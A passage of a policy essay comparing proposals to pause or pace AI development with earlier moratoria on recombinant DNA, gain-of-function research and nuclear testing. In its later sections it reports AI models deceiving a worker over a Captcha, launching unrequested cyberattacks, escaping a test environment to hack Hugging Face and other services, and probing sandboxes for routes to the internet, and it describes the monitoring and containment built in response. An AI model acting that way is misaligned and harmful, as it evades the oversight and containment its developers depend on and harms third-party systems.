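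The argument is sound but incomplete, because much of the effect might come late. Chinese developers could go on copying the models that American companies had already released, and would lose that benefit mainly as they caught up and ran out of better models to learn from. Suppose they caught up after three months and then advanced at half speed. At the end of a year they would lead by four and a half months, half the lead they would have had at full speed. If they had started six months behind, they would lead by three months. The gaps and the half-speed figure are only illustrations, and the result depends heavily on them.

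It is hard to estimate from past performance how much Chinese AI developers depend on copying the leaders. One would expect them to follow closely without overtaking if they relied on copying, and much the same if they did original work but had fewer chips. A pause would help them overtake much more if they were doing original work.

Whether work moves elsewhere also depends on how the pause is designed. Lifland and colleagues suggest that during a temporary halt the government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. This would preserve the companies' revenue and give customers less reason to switch to Chinese models. But it would also keep the best American models available for distillation, unless the companies got better at detecting it.

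In the strict sense, a pause displaces work when people, money or customers leave because of it. Maniatis moved to another state within months, and an AI researcher with a foreign job offer could leave as quickly. The researcher could not take the chips along, which would limit how much work moved at first. A shift to private money helped stem cell scientists recover, but it would do little for an AI company under a legal pause, because AI developers already depend on private investors. The company's investors could, however, fund a developer in a country without a pause.

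Companies might also change their methods, as Genentech did. A pause that covered only large training runs could lead developers to spend more on better tools for existing models or on running them longer on each problem. Genentech's synthetic gene avoided the hazard that the rules were meant to control, but if an AI developer reached the same capabilities with smaller training runs, the hazard would remain.

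## How AI pause proposals have used these precedents since 2023

People arguing about AI have cited these cases as proof that people can hold back a promising technology, as a model to copy, and as a warning. One real pause is enough to prove that pausing is possible, but a case is useful as a model or a warning only if the reasons it succeeded or failed still apply. Writers often show that scientists once paused and then conclude, without further argument, that AI developers could do it the same way.

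### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked for a six-month pause, argues from history in only one sentence and a footnote. The sentence states that society has "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies, and the footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification (heritable genome editing), gain-of-function research and eugenics.

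The examples vary in quality. NIH's gain-of-function pause had stopped only a few projects and had ended more than five years before the letter. Eugenics is an odd example of a pause, because it was a set of policies, including forced sterilisation, that governments gave up after doing great harm. Human cloning and heritable genome editing are better examples, because scientists have mostly refrained from both. But neither was earning much money, while AI was already attracting large investments.

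Nine days later, the institute offered a stronger case in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It answered the question of whether anyone had done this before with "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA," and added that the conference's rules had led to huge progress in biotechnology. This simplifies the history, because scientists had deferred only two types of experiment, not the whole technique, and they met at Asilomar to end the moratorium and agreed there on terms for resuming work.

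The institute also promoted two older documents in its newsletter (2023), the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists on the American atomic bomb project urged restraint in using the bomb against Japan. The government used it anyway, so the episode is mainly evidence that officials can ignore scientists' warnings.

Others compared the 2023 letter directly with the Berg letter. The Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) called the 1974 request a first in the history of science and said that "it has happened again". The two letters asked for similar things but came from very different people. Berg and his co-signers ran leading laboratories in the field and were giving up their own experiments. The institute's staff wrote the 2023 letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and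 Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Most of its 31,810 signatories had no large training run to stop.

The institute knew that only a "very small pool of actors" could train such models, so a few signatures from the heads of the companies involved would have mattered more than all the others. The companies did not agree to stop. They kept accelerating and invested vast sums in infrastructure, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter had asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not pause quickly, but no government did.

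### Was there anything to do with six months?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recalls that the question about pausing in 2023 was always "what would you do with the extra time?" His reason for not pausing then is that the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment (whether they would reliably do what people wanted) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

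Amodei is probably right that later models are far more informative. The institute's FAQ has a small piece of evidence against him, a test in which GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a worker hired online into solving a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out computers. But one staged deception would not have given researchers much to study.

The organisers of Asilomar had a better answer to his question. They used the moratorium to agree on precautions. They could do this without learning much more about the hazards, because airlocks and weakened bacteria would help contain an organism whether or not it was dangerous.

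The 2023 letter also called for developers and outside experts to write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is much more than Asilomar attempted, and nobody in 2023 knew how to do it. If the pause was meant to make models safe through six months of research, Amodei's objection is strong.

This argument is weaker if the purpose of a pause was to build institutions. The letter proposed new regulators, outside audits and tracking of large pools of computing power, and officials could have started on all of these without more capable models to study. Amodei's own first proposal in 2026, to place outside evaluators inside each company, did not depend on better models either. The institute conceded its measures would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would create the political will for them.

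### Asilomar as a blueprint, and its critics

A 2024 commentary in Fortune argued that this history should be a blueprint for safer AI because the approach had "worked well for nuclear technology, DNA, and the Internet." It proposed a version of the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. Attendance would be limited to two dozen AI scientists from all the key countries, who would have to be free of commercial and political interests.

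That condition would have excluded most Asilomar participants, who wanted to do the research they were regulating. It would also exclude most people who know how to train a frontier model. The nuclear example is doubtful too, because scientists at Pugwash could advise governments but had no power to stop a test. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 116 nuclear tests in 1958, the year after the first Pugwash conference.

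The fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in 2025 prompted criticism of the conference. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who spoke there, told Connecticut Public (2025) that most participants were more excited about the research than worried about its dangers. He remembers them calling colleagues from the payphone with news of the latest advances. This suggests that they were eager to resume the research, which helps explain how they agreed on rules in four days. AI developers might be just as eager, but that could also lead them to accept rules that are too weak.

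The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* criticises the habit of treating Asilomar as a model for scientific self-government, arguing that the approach may protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust. Events in Cambridge in 1976 support this, since some residents took the scientists' caution as an admission of guilt and the city then wrote its own rules. Even if Asilomar is poor evidence that scientists should write their own rules, it can still be good evidence that they can stop their research, which is the Future of Life Institute's point.

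### How scholars use nuclear history

Academic writers on AI governance often use the nuclear analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that software is hard to detect and that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.

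Hatz replies that scholars can learn from nuclear history without assuming that AI and nuclear technology are alike, and sorts the lessons in the reviewed works by purpose. Some lessons supply concepts, such as deterrence, and some identify policies that failed. Others use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology.

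| Nuclear precedent | Lesson for AI | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy | In a crisis, governments may consider ideas that would normally seem naive | Proof |
| The Baruch Plan, the version presented to the United Nations | Rivals will reject a plan that seems to lock in one country's lead | Warning |
| Soviet spying on the American bomb project | Key ideas leak, so a leader cannot count on having spare time for safety work at the end | Warning |
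| The International Atomic Energy Agency | An agency could set standards and check compliance, although software is harder to monitor than uranium | Model, with changes |
| Control of material for nuclear weapons | Governments could control advanced chips in a similar way | Model |
| The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Inspectors need to be able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones | Model |

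Hatz does not discuss the 1958–61 testing moratorium or the test-ban treaties. The omission is surprising because the moratorium is the closest nuclear precedent for an AI pause. Scholars have mostly written about the invention of the bomb, the agencies that oversee nuclear material and the treaties that limited finished weapons. In none of these cases did rivals pause development and then have to decide whether to resume.

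The review also reports general problems with arguing from history. Nobody can test whether a different policy would have worked in the 1940s, and there has been only one nuclear age. AI is also developing so quickly that the most useful comparison may change faster than scholars can publish.

### A treaty that could last for decades

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would go much further than the 2023 letter. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI much smarter than people until someone could build it safely, which the researchers think might take decades.

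The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip managed about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would pass the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Somebody with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a model that required approval without getting it, but could not quickly train one above the upper limit.

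Better algorithms could make a model more capable without more computation, so the treaty would also restrict some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists will accept prohibitions on research.

Asilomar gives that claim only limited support. Seven months after the moratorium began, most of the scientists there accepted a short list of forbidden experiments in exchange for permission to do nearly everything else. NIH started to relax the rules substantially within four years. The draft treaty, by contrast, would bar AI researchers from much of the work they were trained for, possibly for the rest of their careers, and officials would check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. National laws against heritable genome editing are a better precedent for a long prohibition, though few scientists have been eager to break them.

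Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute told critics that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but by late 2025 a pause of that length might have eliminated the entire American lead.

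### Anthropic's conditional offer

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which had not paused in 2023, said it would be good for the world to have the option to pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warns that AI systems might become able to design their own successors (recursive self-improvement). The company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. It would not stop alone, because that would only change which company led.

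The Soviet Union similarly promised in 1959 not to test nuclear weapons unless the Western powers resumed testing. That promise took effect immediately and without inspectors, while Anthropic's depends on a verification system that does not exist. Quartz also cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. That withdrawal will make it harder for Anthropic to persuade rivals to rely on its new promise.

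Favaro and Clark cite the INF Treaty as proof that countries can verify limits on a complex technology. But they warn that such verification systems took decades to build, and that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos". In a television interview, Clark compared the AI industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, but he also made the more hopeful point that fierce rivals had still managed to limit their weapons.

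The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, is an imperfect example of a pause. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy existing missiles, which inspectors could count, and it did not stop a line of research. It collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. The 1958 testing moratorium would have been a closer match and would have complicated the argument about time. The nuclear powers stopped testing about ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer because they did not wait for a verification system, but they also had no protection when one of them prepared to leave the moratorium.

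The concealment problem may be less severe than Favaro and Clark suggest. Baker, in one of the works Hatz reviewed, concludes that governments might make an AI treaty no harder to verify than what they have handled with nuclear weapons. They would have to focus on chips and develop the verification methods in advance. Anthropic's plan to research verification systems fits that advice.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a reply that month by Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and security. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the history of arms control "an inadequate model for the future", for the same reasons Anthropic gave: training runs are easy to hide, chips have many uses, and whoever cheats could take the lead. Goldstein mostly agrees with the company and supports its attempt to organise a collective response.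 He also argues that a pause would be impossible to enforce without control over the chip supply chain.

His main addition is China, which Anthropic's statement never names. Goldstein doubts Beijing would cooperate and thinks its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. He may be right about the motive, but countries can agree to a pause for selfish reasons. In 1958, American officials thought Moscow wanted a test ban partly to keep the bomb from other countries, and the moratorium still lasted 34 months. The harder problem is finding terms that both governments believe will serve them.

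### Employees ask for the tools to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They said no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

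The statement cites no historical case, but some signers added nuclear comparisons in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that improves AI to a runaway chain reaction, and Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom. These comparisons describe how dangerous or important the technology is but offer no evidence about whether anyone can slow it down.

The signers resembled Berg's group much more than most signers of the 2023 letter did. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who could slow some of the work themselves, but they did not offer to defer any training runs. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, came closest to Berg's approach when he commented that he wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

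### Three inspections or seven

Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (August 2026) makes the most detailed use of the test-ban talks. It starts from the dispute of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than seismologists' findings. The eventual treaty left out underground tests because only those required inspectors.

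Daley applies this to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Both would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each side some warning of what the other was doing but would not limit how capable the models became. Daley considers this a weaker bargain but an easier one to reach.

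Even this modest agreement would run into trouble, because solving one verification problem can make another worse. Closer monitoring gives more assurance of compliance but exposes more secrets. Hiding those secrets leaves more doubt, which opponents at home can use to demand closer monitoring. Better AI would help inspectors spot cheating, but also help them work out things they were not supposed to learn.

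The test-ban talks partly support this, since conservative senators wanted a system without gaps while Khrushchev feared what inspectors would learn.

Technical evidence influenced the number of inspections the United States demanded more than Daley suggests. The United States lowered that number after Project Vela's findings, so better science brought the American and Soviet positions closer. But it could not produce a complete ban once Khrushchev refused all inspections.

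Daley limits the comparison, calling it "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's ability to destroy the other, even if one was slightly ahead. If a lead in AI could give one country a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to warn its rival. In that case, the analogy helps with designing inspections but gives no reason to expect an agreement.

### Amodei's September essay and the "Cold War" reply

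In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and he cited a recent incident at OpenAI in which a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the internet.

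Amodei did not ask anyone to halt training. He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made such coordination difficult.
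3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verification.

He modeled the evaluators on government bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. On-site evaluators would answer one objection to the biological precedents, which is that nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium of 1974–75. But a bank regulator can punish a bank that refuses to cooperate, while evaluators invited in by a company depend on its goodwill.

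The essay drew wider support from company leaders than the 2023 letter had. Elon Musk of SpaceX backed both, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had not signed the letter. All three now publicly agreed that a slower pace was needed, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Their companies would have to slow down, so this appeal was closer to the Berg letter than any earlier one, although agreeing in a social media post is much easier than deferring an experiment. President Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

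Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, because he thought a Chinese lead would be dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded to this by calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. China's foreign ministry was milder and called for all parties to work together.

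*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes a more useful version of the criticism from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. The Baruch Plan failed partly because Moscow saw it as a way to preserve an American lead, and Beijing has similar grounds for suspicion.

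Such cooperation may still be possible, though. The United States restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s and 1960s, yet the two countries agreed to the moratorium and the 1963 treaty, both of which applied equally to each side. China might accept an AI slowdown on similar terms, but not one that let American companies keep advancing at a pace they chose.

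Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, and the White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China. On 29 September, the White House issued the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Like the promises of 1958, the accord relies on each party to keep its word, but it is much less demanding than those promises, under which the nuclear powers stopped testing altogether.

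### Gene scientists as a guide

In October the biological precedents reached a wider audience through American public radio. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' example. He described the AI race as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. A follow-up aired the next day, and the Arkansas station KASU carried it as *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (2026).

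"Gene editing scientists" could mean either of two groups with different histories. The molecular biologists of 1974 stopped some experiments together after one letter. The scientists who have debated heritable editing since 2015 never agreed on a moratorium, and one of their colleagues ignored the existing rules. The 1974 biologists could act together more easily because they relied on one another for materials and had to publish to get credit, whereas an AI company can profit from a model without publishing its training methods.

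Some writers have used genome editing to argue about character more than policy. Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026) contrasts people who want to accelerate AI with biologists such as Jennifer Doudna, who know how little they understand. There is some truth in this, but it leaves out less humble biologists, such as the San Francisco researchers who used an uncertified plasmid in the race to copy the insulin gene, and He Jiankui, who edited embryos in secret. Doudna herself declined to sign the 2019 call for a moratorium and asked for penalties, which suggests she did not expect humility to be enough.

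Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* also draws on genome editing. Its guests look for lessons about assessing risks and governing a new technology, but the series is not about a pause.

Explicit appeals to the gain-of-function pause seem rare, apart from the footnote in the 2023 letter, possibly because the case is awkward for both sides. Supporters of an AI pause would have to explain why such a small restriction took three years to replace, and opponents would have to admit that it stopped some work without obviously driving it abroad.

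The precedent of pausing risky virus experiments deserves more attention, because officials spent over a decade struggling to define the research they wanted to stop. The Future of Life Institute had the same difficulty when critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and it suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a substitute. A computation limit is clearer than the wording officials used for virus experiments, but it can miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train, much as a list of dangerous pathogens misses harmless ones that an experiment might make dangerous.

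### Pacing in place of a pause

In his second essay, published in November 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He still wanted developers to slow down, and he added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely.

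This is hard to reconcile with his company's statement in June, which favoured having the option to pause temporarily. His first argument works against a pause that China could ignore, but not against the verified international pause that Anthropic described. The other two are stronger against a permanent stop than against a short one. A temporary pause would only postpone the benefits of AI, and even someone who believes safe development is possible might want more time to get it right. Amodei may have concluded that nobody could build the verification system soon enough.

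He proposed that legislation should require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It should also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic said it had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily.

A limit on recursive self-improvement would resemble the Partial Test Ban Treaty more than the 1958 testing moratorium, because it would restrict one especially dangerous activity and let other development continue. The treaty reduced fallout, but weapon designers kept improving their warheads through underground tests. AI developers would have the same incentive to make progress in whatever ways the law still allowed, so much would depend on whether the law restricted the right activity.

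## Tests, experiments and funding compared with AI training runs

Most proposals to pause AI would restrict training runs, whereas the earlier moratoria stopped explosions, laboratory experiments or funding for experiments. A training run resembles each of these in some ways but does not closely match any. In the table, the gain-of-function column describes the experiments, although the government stopped only their funding. The AI column describes the largest runs at frontier companies.

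| | Nuclear test | Recombinant DNA experiment | Gain-of-function experiment | Edited pregnancy | AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Event or process** | An explosion, after months of preparation | Weeks or months of laboratory work | Weeks or months of laboratory work | One embryo transfer, then a pregnancy | Weeks or months of computing, which can stop and restart |
| **Visible to outsiders** | Usually, above a certain size | Only if scientists publish | Only through grant records and papers | Only if someone reveals it | Hard to tell from other computing |
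| **Who can do it** | Three governments in 1958, four by 1960 | A small but growing number of laboratories | A few specialist laboratories | In principle, many fertility clinics | A few companies |
| **Makes the product** | No | Sometimes, as with bacteria that make insulin | It makes the virus, but the aim is knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| **What may continue** | Design, production and deployment | Most other genetic research | Other virus research and exempted projects | Laboratory research and embryo testing | Use of existing models and, usually, smaller runs |
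| **What delay costs** | Confidence in new designs, and perhaps a military lead | Credit for discoveries, and later drugs | Knowledge that might help with vaccines | Little, for most couples | Revenue, a lead over rivals, and benefits to users |

### Stopping tests and stopping production

When the three powers stopped testing in 1958, they kept the weapons they had and could build more of any design they trusted. Their laboratories went on designing new weapons, and Los Alamos carried out tiny hydronuclear experiments. The moratorium mainly held back designs that nobody wanted to deploy untested.

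A training run produces the model itself, so a developer that stops all training will have no new model at the end of the pause, however good its designs are. A training pause is therefore stricter than a test ban. A closer nuclear equivalent is a halt to making plutonium and enriched uranium for warheads, which four of the nuclear powers have declared. Such a halt leaves existing weapons in place, as a training pause does existing models.

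A developer can run as many copies of a finished model as its chips allow. If it stopped training and used the freed chips for its existing models, far more copies could be running the next day. Factories could also keep building nuclear weapons during a test ban, but much more slowly than a developer can add copies of a model. A training pause therefore does little to reduce the dangers that today's models already pose.

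The difference between testing and training mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. OpenAI was testing the models at the time, not training them. It immediately stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A rule that banned only training would not have covered those jobs.

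Training itself can also be dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Many of these tasks now involve writing and running code, so a model can attack other computers before its developer has finished making it safe. In this respect, reinforcement learning is more like the ferret experiments than like designing a warhead on paper, because the hazard can escape during the work and isolating the work reduces the risk.

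### Signals and records

A training run produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test, which gave test-ban monitors a specific event to investigate. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. AI monitors would therefore need to watch every large cluster of chips continuously or see the operators' records.

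Inspectors with access to a company's records may still not be allowed to publish what they find. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in 2026. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR did list the important evidence it had to leave out. Governments checking an AI pause would probably face the same objection, and a rival government would have even more use for the secrets than another developer would.

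### Where a run begins and ends

Governments can count nuclear explosions, so a ban on all of them is easy to state, apart from disputes over very small ones. Training runs are harder to count because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue weeks later, or repeatedly give a released model further training. A rule against new training runs would need to specify how much additional training turns an existing model into a new one.

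A developer can stop and restart a training run easily, so it can easily begin a pause and easily leave it. In 1961 the United States needed ten days to carry out one small nuclear test, and the large Soviet series had taken months to prepare. A developer that kept its chips and engineers busy with other work might restart a saved run within days, so other parties to an AI pause could have much less warning of a withdrawal.

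### Few developers, large costs

Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, which should make a pause easier to negotiate. Reaching every fertility clinic or every biologist who worked with plasmids would have been much harder. But these companies compete for customers and investors, while most of the scientists who signed the Berg letter risked losing only discoveries.

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the three months to June 2026. The loss was about $135 million a day, and many of OpenAI's costs would continue during a pause. Revenue had grown 18 percent from the previous quarter, which disappointed some shareholders. Anthropic's revenue in the same three months exceeded $11.5 billion.

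The public also loses more from a delay in AI training than from a delay in heritable genome editing, where most couples can have embryos tested instead. People waiting for a better AI model can keep using the current one, but only for tasks it can already do.

### Thirty-four months at the pace of 2026

The nuclear powers stopped testing for 34 months in 1958–61. AI has recently been advancing so fast that a pause of that length would mean something very different.

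METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely about software. At that rate, it would double about 9.4 times in 34 months, which multiplies it by about 700. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, so on this trend they would reach about 18,800 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work.

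Costs have also fallen. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall about 1,400-fold over 34 months. A test question that cost 30 cents to answer would then cost about a fiftieth of a cent.

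Neither trend would continue at this rate during a real pause, because both depend on new models. METR's figure has risen as developers have released more capable models. Engineers could still lengthen the tasks that existing models can complete by building better tools around the models or letting them run longer, but probably not 700-fold.

The fall in cost likewise comes largely from new models that do the same work more cheaply. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites an example from Epoch in which OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question on a science test in January 2025. A later model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched its score for 0.04 cents a question in mid-2026. A training pause in January 2025 would have prevented Luna's development.

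Chips would still get cheaper during an AI pause. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of achieving a given score has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing power. If they are comparing compound rates, cheaper computing alone would cut the cost of a given score only about 3.4-fold in 34 months.

Research on methods would probably continue unless the pause also covered it. Its pace is uncertain, but even a partial slowdown would make a large difference over 34 months.

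| Pace during the pause | Growth in task length | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2026 | 700-fold | 1,400-fold |
| Half as fast | 26-fold | 38-fold |
| A quarter as fast | 5-fold | 6-fold |

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives reasons to expect a large slowdown and reasons to expect a small one. Some better methods may emerge only in larger training runs, so researchers confined to small ones might never find them. But AI models already do much of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI is helping with the research.

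Davidson thinks this doubling shows that a shortage of computing power does not yet severely limit research, though it might later. During a pause, existing models could continue doing research. If developers also used the chips freed from large runs for thousands of small experiments, some methods might improve faster.

### Why a fixed computation limit would weaken

Better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation. A fixed limit on training computation would therefore allow more capable models every year. Epoch's 13-fold figure measures the cost of running models, not training them, so it cannot be used to estimate how quickly this would happen.

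Suppose instead, purely for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After 34 months, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22. A training run at the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would then produce a model that would have needed about 2.2 × 10²⁵ calculations at the start. If methods improved half as fast, the factor would be about 4.7.

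To hold capability steady in the faster case, officials would have to lower the limit to about 4.5 × 10²². That would make cheating easier, because the 16 advanced chips that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored could reach the lower limit in about a month, instead of the roughly two years needed to reach the original one.

Seismologists kept getting better at detecting explosions, so test-ban monitors could police a lower threshold in later decades than in 1960. Progress in AI, by contrast, would make a computation limit harder to police. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research on better algorithms, but small experiments on ordinary computers would be even harder to detect than training runs.

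A long pause could also end with a sudden jump in capability, if developers used the methods and chips they had accumulated for one very large training run. The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium in a similar way, with 59 tests in the autumn of 1961. Officials could reduce the jump by raising the computation limit in steps when the pause ended.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own frontier training. These pauses are the closest anyone has come to the AI pause people have debated since 2023, although they were short and covered only one company.

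| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| **How long** | Two weeks | 20 September to 1 October |
| **What prompted it** | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
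| **Who decided** | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **What had to change** | Stronger isolation of research jobs and wider monitoring | Additional safeguards, which by November included training offline |

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had already committed, in its Preparedness Framework, to slow development in such a case until it had the right safeguards, and it did slow down. But by then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it both set the rule and judged whether the rule applied.

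OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

OpenAI used the time mainly for containment. It separated jobs that ran untrusted code from one another and from the internet, so that a model that broke through one barrier would meet another. It also extended its monitoring, which is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation used to run the models it monitors, and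 this overhead continues after work resumes.

This is a fairly good answer to Amodei's question about what anyone would do with extra time, and the Asilomar organisers had much the same one. But OpenAI apparently did not finish the work in August, since a research model's internet access led to another pause a month later.

During the September pause, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It expected to have to pause again as AI developed. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that AI developers could not yet do this as rigorously as the aviation or nuclear industries.

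According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a job stops automatically if monitors find that its model has reached the internet, and that a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, include ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these weaknesses, but they still existed after the August improvements.

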